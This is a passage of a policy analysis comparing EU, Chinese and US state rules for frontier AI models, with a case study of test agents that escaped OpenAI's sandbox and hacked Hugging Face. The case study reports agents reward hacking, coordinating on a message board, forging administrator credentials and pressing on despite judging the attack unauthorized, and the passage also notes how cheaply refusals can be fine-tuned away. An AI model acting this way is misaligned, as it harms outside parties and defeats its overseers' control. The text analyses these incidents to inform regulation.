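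However, the code lets each developer define acceptable risk for itself, within broad limits. The Commission can object, but a company that badly wants to publish a model has a lot of influence over the standard it has to meet.

### A third of the original training

Linnet's users can also become providers if they change the model enough. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the change must make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to apply, the European Commission (2025) suggested in its guidelines that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

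For Linnet, a third of 5 × 10^25 is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Suppose somebody fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals, and that 32 billion of its parameters are active:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

That is nearly a million times smaller than the threshold. A fine-tuning run of this size can easily remove a model's refusals, and much smaller runs often do. The person who turns Linnet into a model that helps with anything therefore takes on none of a provider's duties, even if they publish the result.

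The line also rises with the size of the original model. Somebody could use 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train Linnet to break into computers and still not count as its provider. That is more than the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes that a new model poses a systemic risk.

A modifier who can't find out how much computation was used to train the original model has to use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so a modifier who doesn't know Linnet's figure faces a stricter limit than one who does. Modifiers who exceed the limit have duties only for what they changed and don't have to document the original developer's work, according to a note by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

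The European Commission had a good reason to set the threshold so high, since a law firm that trains Linnet on its contracts shouldn't have to write a safety report. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

Officials have some room to depart from the threshold, because the guidelines call it indicative. They could argue that removing every refusal from Linnet significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so takes only 10^19 operations. But people who modify models will reasonably rely on the Commission's published figure, and a court might not let the Commission fine someone who used a millionth of that compute.

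It would be better to add a second test based on what the modifier did. For example, if someone publishes a version of a systemic-risk model with its safeguards removed, the Commission could treat them as the provider of that version. Some people would publish anonymously, but large repositories could take such versions down, and most companies would avoid them.

Orrick also notes that later training by the original developer never creates a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore probably the same model as Kimi K3 under European law, although it did far better on Moonshot's hacking test. A provider's duties still last for the model's whole life, and the provider has to reassess the model when its risks change. An outside developer who made the same improvement might have no duties.

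### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrections and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

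Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The extra time applies to DeepSeek's R1 but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on August 5, 2025.

The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also added the ban on undressing tools that followed the Grok episode. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, so in 2026 Europe is regulating models more actively than many of the systems people build with them.

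The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

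The rules faced their first test in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered this (Euronews, relayed in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

The power to order a model's withdrawal works well for hosted models. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from Europe, the company could do it within hours, as it did in June. Unlike the US Commerce Department's letter, the order would rest on a power that legislators wrote for this purpose. But the word "recall" overstates what an order could achieve for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because existing copies would keep working.

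The AI Office is also small for this job. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can't thoroughly test every leading model, so they depend on what companies tell them. The European Commission still describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice".

Companies don't always tell the EU enough. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about one of OpenAI's hacking incidents from the company's blog. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports this along with the Commission's new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be more useful than the complaints channel, since outsiders can rarely see a model's test results.

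### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through an API. They don't apply to companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. A bank in Shanghai can therefore use a model internally, and a laboratory can train one of any size, without filing anything under the measures.

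A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this requirement broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. They had more than 700 models on file by the end of 2025. An app that only calls a filed model needs a simpler registration.

A 2024 technical standard sets out the requirements for the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The limit on refusals is a good idea, and security researchers, whose requests Western models often refuse, might welcome a similar one.

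The tests cover 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and "socialist values", followed by discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The standard describes malicious software and biological weapons as longer-term concerns but leaves them off the list. A chatbot that is careful about politics could therefore pass even if it gives excellent advice on hacking.

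China's rules make providers legally responsible for what their models generate, as if they had produced the content themselves. When illegal content appears, providers must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it. If customers use the service to break the law, providers must warn them, limit their access or close their accounts, and must also keep records and tell the authorities. American law leaves most of this to the provider's judgment.

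Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label AI-generated content, with a visible or audible notice if it might mislead people and a hidden mark in the file's data. Social media platforms have to check for the hidden marks and warn readers. Europe's Act has required machine-readable marks on new systems' output since August 2, 2026, and on older systems' output since December 2. Labels work well while a company runs the model, but someone who runs a downloaded image model at home can usually leave them out.

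### Publishing and exporting Chinese weights

The 2023 measures barely affect a company that publishes weights for the rest of the world. Moonshot wasn't offering a service to the Chinese public merely by uploading Kimi K3's weights, and a Brazilian company that runs K3 for Brazilians doesn't have to file anything in Beijing. Moonshot does have to comply for its own chatbot in China, as does any other company that builds a public service there on K3.

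Developers meet some of the requirements of Chinese law by training their models to avoid sensitive subjects, and this avoidance remains when someone else runs the weights. It is no harder to remove than other refusals. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions that China censors.

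Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that the Chinese government had not yet decided whether to restrict open releases, although outsiders have long expected it to. Xi Jinping had just called for more open-source development, but in the same speech he wanted AI to be secure and controllable. Webster notes that the 2023 measures likewise commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

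On October 16 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until November 15. Exporters of these technologies already have to register each export in advance until the ministries adopt the final list.

The draft uses several tests to decide which models to restrict. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions training with more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. The draft would also bar developers from exporting a model of any size if they trained it on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive class of national data, and then used it to provide a service. They would need an export licence if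 they used the less sensitive "important data" instead.

These tests are more varied than the single American threshold. Unlike a fixed number of operations, a ranking by ability adjusts as models improve, although companies will argue about how to measure ability. The rule on sensitive data covers a risk that compute thresholds miss, since even a small model can reveal what it learned from secret files.

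Chinese officials treat services much as American officials did in 2014. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that selling a model abroad counts as an export if restricted technology moves from China to another country. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, but letting foreign customers use it through an API, an app or a website would not. Developers can also put small versions on phones and other devices without a licence, even though this sends weights abroad.

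These rules rank the risks sensibly. If Linnet's developer were Chinese, it would need a licence to install Linnet at a customer's data centre in São Paulo, but not to sell the customer API access. It would get a licence automatically if it ran Linnet on its own cloud in Brazil, where it would keep control of the model file.

The treatment of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Technology that is already public is exempt, including the Kimi K3 weights that Moonshot published in July. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin (财新网), reports that later open releases can get automatic licences. As in American export law, a developer would face more scrutiny for sending a model's weights to one foreign customer than for publishing them.

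Even with automatic approval, the developer has to tell the government first. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within days, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and then released their models openly and licensed them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek, so the registration did not open any new market. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. If that model is as large as K3, it exceeded the proposed parameter limit, and Moonshot presumably had to register too.

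For now the requirement delays very little. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models but "is making clear that it can", which seems right. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is just before publication, and China now has a procedure that applies then. To use it for safety, officials would need to examine a model's abilities before approving its release, and the draft's automatic licences suggest they don't plan to do so routinely.

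The proposal does address one kind of dangerous ability directly. It would forbid the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Officials may find these categories hard to apply. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to come mostly from its general skill at programming. If such general models count as flaw-finding technology, the control covers most leading Chinese models, but if they don't, it misses some of the country's best hacking tools.

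China says that the rules target no particular country. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with the American AI Diffusion Rule, which favoured some countries. This slightly overstates the difference, because China's commerce ministry also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and misuse under both laws

Several simple cases show how differently the EU's model rules and China's 2023 measures apply.

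| Case | EU rules for general-purpose models | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app in China runs on a very small model | Not covered | Covered |
| A developer sells a large model only to businesses | Covered in the EU | Usually not covered |
| A thief copies the weights of a leading model | Developer had a duty to guard them | No specific duty to guard weights |
| A developer publishes a leading model's weights | Covered as a supply to the EU market | Not covered unless someone also runs a public service in China |
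| Someone removes a model's refusals and uses it at home | Not covered | Not covered |

Distillation causes trouble for both sets of rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a rival that trains a student model on Linnet's answers has made its own model rather than modified Linnet, and it becomes a provider when it brings that model to the European market. The Act doesn't forbid the copying, but it affects the student in two ways.

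First, the Act's introduction counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material made by a model. On a natural reading, this includes the operations Linnet performs to write the answers but not those used to train Linnet. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. A teacher model with a trillion active parameters would have needed 2.3 × 10^23 operations to write the estimated 115 billion tokens in Moonshot's exchanges with Claude, or about 2% of the European threshold.

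A small student model could therefore learn some of Linnet's most dangerous skills with far fewer than 10^25 training operations. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it individually. The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with this better, because in some cases it also counted the operations used to train the teacher model.

The training summary may be more useful. Under the Commission's template, providers must state whether they trained on synthetic data, including through distillation, and which models generated it. Open-source developers must publish the summary too. Moonshot would therefore have to disclose whether it used Claude's answers to train any model it offered in Europe. A company that used fake accounts may well lie, but officials could then fine it for a false summary, which is easier to prove than how much its model gained from distillation.

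China's measures require providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources. Training on answers bought with stolen credit cards seems to violate this rule. But the Chinese internet regulator seems very unlikely to enforce it against some of China's most admired companies on behalf of an American company that doesn't sell its models in China. The October proposal wouldn't help a Chinese developer either, because it leaves foreign customers free to collect a restricted model's answers through an API.

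Each law covers a part of fine-tuning that the other misses. Europe requires Linnet's developer to consider tampering before it publishes the weights, but mostly ignores the person who does the tampering. China's measures don't cover the publication. But if a company removes Linnet's refusals and puts the result in a public chatbot in China, the company has to get the service assessed and take responsibility for its output, whether the fine-tuning took 10^19 operations or 10^25. One law could impose both duties, and neither would make the other harder to enforce.

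China's approach is strongest against misuse through a customer's account. Providers of public services must watch for illegal use and report it, however small the model. Separate rules require providers to check users' identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish what they generate. In Europe, the code of practice mentions filtering requests and limiting access to trusted users as possible safeguards, but the underlying duty applies only to models with systemic risk, so it might not cover a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking.

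A serious drawback of China's system is that the records that identify a hacker also identify someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. European lawmakers could copy the duty to act on serious crimes but not the list of forbidden subjects, though they would still have to decide how long providers may keep everyone's conversations.

The Chinese duties are also mainly domestic. Suppose a criminal in Manila uses Moonshot's API to break into a hospital in Lyon. The 2023 measures protect the public in mainland China, so they don't clearly require Moonshot to stop the criminal or warn the hospital. If Kimi K3 is above the European threshold and on sale in the EU, the AI Act requires Moonshot to reduce the risk of such attacks. But a team of 36 in Brussels would have to enforce that duty against a company in Beijing.

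## The model that left OpenAI's test environment: risk before any release or sale

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model repository. The model mostly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had not published the prototype's weights or offered it to any customer, so laws that apply when a company exports, sells or provides a model mostly did not cover it.

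### A hacking test that reached a real company

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, and in each an agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers to learn what the models could do without them. This is a normal way to run such a test, and Britain's AI Security Institute did the same with its simulated company network.

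According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet on July 8 and began looking for the answers to their tasks. Some looked on Hugging Face. They got in using login details that people had accidentally exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

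OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they pooled their findings on a message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives figures from an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents declined to join in. One agent that took part wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on.

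Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI puts much of the blame on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing a task in a way its developer didn't intend. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because a public description of the test suggested that a correct answer wasn't enough. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check for anything more, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

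OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, the day before agents got back onto the internet.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to the police, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, linked it to the break-in the next day, and told the public on July 21.

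The safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers would probably have helped. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. Still, OpenAI was monitoring its customers' use of its models more closely than it monitored this test.

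### Meta's disclosure and OpenAI's pause

On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) says that Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta, had given the model internet access by mistake. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular said there had been no "sandbox escape" and that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem with its test environment.

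OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident at Irregular. According to OpenAI, the made-up name of the target in one exercise happened to match a real internet domain, and the models had internet access although their instructions said they didn't. These cases show less alarming capabilities than OpenAI's July incident, since nobody had blocked the models' internet access. But they reflect at least as badly on the industry, because three leading developers had trouble at the same testing firm, and a law that covered only developers might not reach that firm.

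The next failure at OpenAI came on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety case for the training, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk was acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a company statement admitting that the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

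OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until October 1. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The article also describes incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites.

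According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company then moved training and testing into an offline environment and had its strongest models look for ways out. They found some, including new routes to the internet. OpenAI was right to look, but it can't be sure it found them all, and its next model may be better at finding them than the models that searched.

### Which laws applied

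The incidents are a useful test of the rules in earlier sections because they happened at a stage before most of those rules apply.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Did it cover OpenAI's prototype in July? |
|---|---|---|
| US control on weights, repealed in November 2026 | Exporting the weights | No, since OpenAI kept them |
| An order like the one against Fable 5 | Use by foreign nationals | Only if the government had sent OpenAI one |
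| EU AI Act | Supplying the model in Europe | Probably not |
| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Supplying a product | No |
| Computer-crime and negligence law | Breaking into a computer, or causing harm through carelessness | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, if it was large enough, though some duties are doubtful |

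The export rules have an exception for staff. Giving a foreign engineer an unreleased model's weights is probably still a deemed export. But this concerns who works on the model, and an entirely American team could have run the same test with the same result.

EU law is less clear, which helps explain why lawyers disagreed when the AI Office began asking about the incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its developer places it on the market, although the developer may have to notify the Commission of a very large model before then. According to the Act's introduction, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. OpenAI could argue that a failed hacking test meets neither condition.

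A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, and it copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already supplying Sol in Europe, it had a continuing duty to manage Sol's risks, and it would be odd if that duty lapsed whenever OpenAI ran Sol on its own machines. Meta's case is similar because Meta had released its model in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

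Ordinary law applies whether or not a model has been released, but the legal responses in this case all come after the damage. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and the warnings from May and June would help its case. A prosecution for hacking would be harder because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in, and American courts have only begun to consider who is responsible when an agent gets into a computer. A group of Republican state attorneys general has asked OpenAI to keep its records.

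### The case for regulating the company

Another way to cover such accidents is to regulate the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. This is usually called entity-based regulation, and it resembles how governments supervise banks. A bank regulator looks at the whole bank, including its reserves and its internal controls, as well as the loans it sells. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House and, later, OpenAI.)

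The July incident strongly supports the argument, because most of the failures were organizational. Separate tests shared a software service that let agents communicate. The team that noticed the problem in May didn't convey its significance to the people who handled the outage in July. Staff restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. A regulator could have examined the prototype's abilities for months without learning any of this, but might have learned some of it by asking OpenAI who had the authority to stop a test and when they would use it.

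Focusing on the developer also avoids having to decide which model a duty applies to. OpenAI was training several research models at once in May and June, and one of them later drove the attack. A law written for finished models has to define when each of these became a separate model, while a developer's duty to keep its agents under control applies to all of them from the start.

Caputo (2025) gives a reason to worry about rules based on training compute, which assume that developers get new abilities mainly by enlarging pretraining. Governments can track pretraining through the huge amounts of hardware it needs. Caputo thought this way of improving models was coming to an end. That prediction looks premature, because pretraining has kept improving since then, but the concern about compute thresholds remains sound. A developer can also improve a model through later training or by letting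 it reason for longer, and neither requires a larger pretraining run.

OpenAI now accepts part of the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These are the right points for checks, but a safety case didn't prevent the problem in September, because one of its main assumptions was false.

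### California's SB 53

California already regulates developers in roughly this way. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer counts as "large" and has more duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

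Later training counts towards the threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 to teach the model to reason and use tools, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But the developer has to use that much computing power itself, so somebody who downloads a finished model and removes its refusals with 10^19 operations doesn't become a covered developer, however large the original was.

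A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

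This improves on rules that begin with a sale, but it leaves a gap. OpenAI's agents first used the message board during training, and they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company could argue that neither is "internal use", which more naturally means activities such as employees writing software with the model. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company assessing risks of that size might pay little attention to weaknesses in its test environment.

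Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Nobody was hurt in July, so the most relevant category is a model that uses deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring. Such behaviour counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce it.

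There is a good argument that the July incident qualifies. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack certain programs, not whether they would get past OpenAI's own controls. At one stage, agents forged administrator credentials, which is plainly deceptive. OpenAI might dispute that the incident greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, but it has publicly called it a "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

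OpenAI told the public two days after it noticed the activity on July 19, so a 15-day deadline would have made no difference if the clock started then. If the clock had started with the alarm on June 27, the deadline would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. Starting the clock when a company notices the activity gives it an incentive not to investigate early signs too carefully. A better rule would start the clock when a company has good reason to suspect an incident, and let the company send a short first report and correct it later.

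### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. The legislature's June 2025 version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have covered a distilled model, meaning one trained on the outputs of a covered model, if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing, even if the distilled model's own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

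Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, which it did in early 2026. The final act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also appears to drop the clause on distilled models, which is a pity because that clause was one of the few attempts in any law to deal with a small model that gets dangerous abilities from a large one.

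The amended act is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

### A voluntary review in Washington

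The federal government has relied on cooperation. The voluntary pre-release review under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. The review also didn't require developers to report accidents during training.

The programme had a difficult start. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed its compulsory licence requirement on Fable 5. Reuters reported that the White House did not finalise a voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests until early August. Officials discussed the testing rules with companies but did not publish them. They said open-weight models would be exempt.

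It's also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants a federal law, so it has a reason to put the point strongly, and the order against Fable 5 remains the clearest public example. But a developer that remembers that order will probably hesitate to decline an invitation from the same government. The public then gets an arrangement that lacks both the predictability of a law and the freedom of a voluntary scheme.

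Some members of Congress want firmer rules. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose incidents. Such rules could also bind outside testers such as Irregular, which state laws on developers mostly don't cover.

### What regulating developers leaves out

Thresholds that exempt small companies also miss some dangerous models. A biology company with $20 million in revenue could train a small, specialised model for designing viruses, and neither state law would cover it. The thresholds also exempt people who strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and they far outnumber large developers.

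Chinese models may also fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20 trillion tokens, pretraining would pass that threshold only if at least 830 billion or so of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, about 30%, were active for each token. Its predecessor used 3.2%. So one of the most capable open-weight models is probably outside both state laws. Even if California's law did cover it, the state would have trouble enforcing its rules in Beijing.

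Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks the difficulty of checking what developers do limits any attempt to regulate advanced AI worldwide. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or running a shopping site. This is a strong objection to a treaty that depends on trust, but a weaker one to domestic law. California can require OpenAI to fix its sandboxes without inspecting data centres in China, and an accident at an American developer can harm people whatever Moonshot is doing.

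Reliance on self-reporting is a more serious weakness. A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI failed to understand its own agents' behaviour for weeks. The company also decides how much to disclose. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter one. OpenAI did publish a long technical report four weeks later and let METR and Redwood investigate, which is more than any law clearly required. Jackson and Ford still found the limits of that investigation more frightening than what it uncovered.

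ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework and follow it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and uses an older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. There are innocent reasons to keep two documents, but a company could put its more demanding promises in the one that regulators find harder to enforce. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

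Inspections would address much of this. A regulator with the right to visit a developer, read its internal alerts and interview staff in private wouldn't have to depend on the company's summary. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but they have to recognise the danger first and be willing to risk their careers.

Regulation could also entrench the largest companies. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, but only 0.05% for one that brings in $20 billion. The revenue threshold protects startups, but not the medium-sized companies most likely to become serious competitors. Regulators could instead phase in the duties, starting with incident reports, which are cheap, and adding inspections as a company's models become more capable.

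The danger is greater if the big developers help to write the rules. Lawfare published a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation that all the most advanced developers would have to obey, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. It also reported that the executive branch was considering such a body. The usual model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA as an example of rules that can keep pace with an industry and draw on its expertise. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. If three of them dominated the new body, they could set standards that suited their own methods and that a newcomer would struggle to meet. The proposal relies on careful design of the body's governance and government supervision to prevent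 this. The body would need enough outsiders to outvote the companies, including some who understand the technology well enough to judge when they should.
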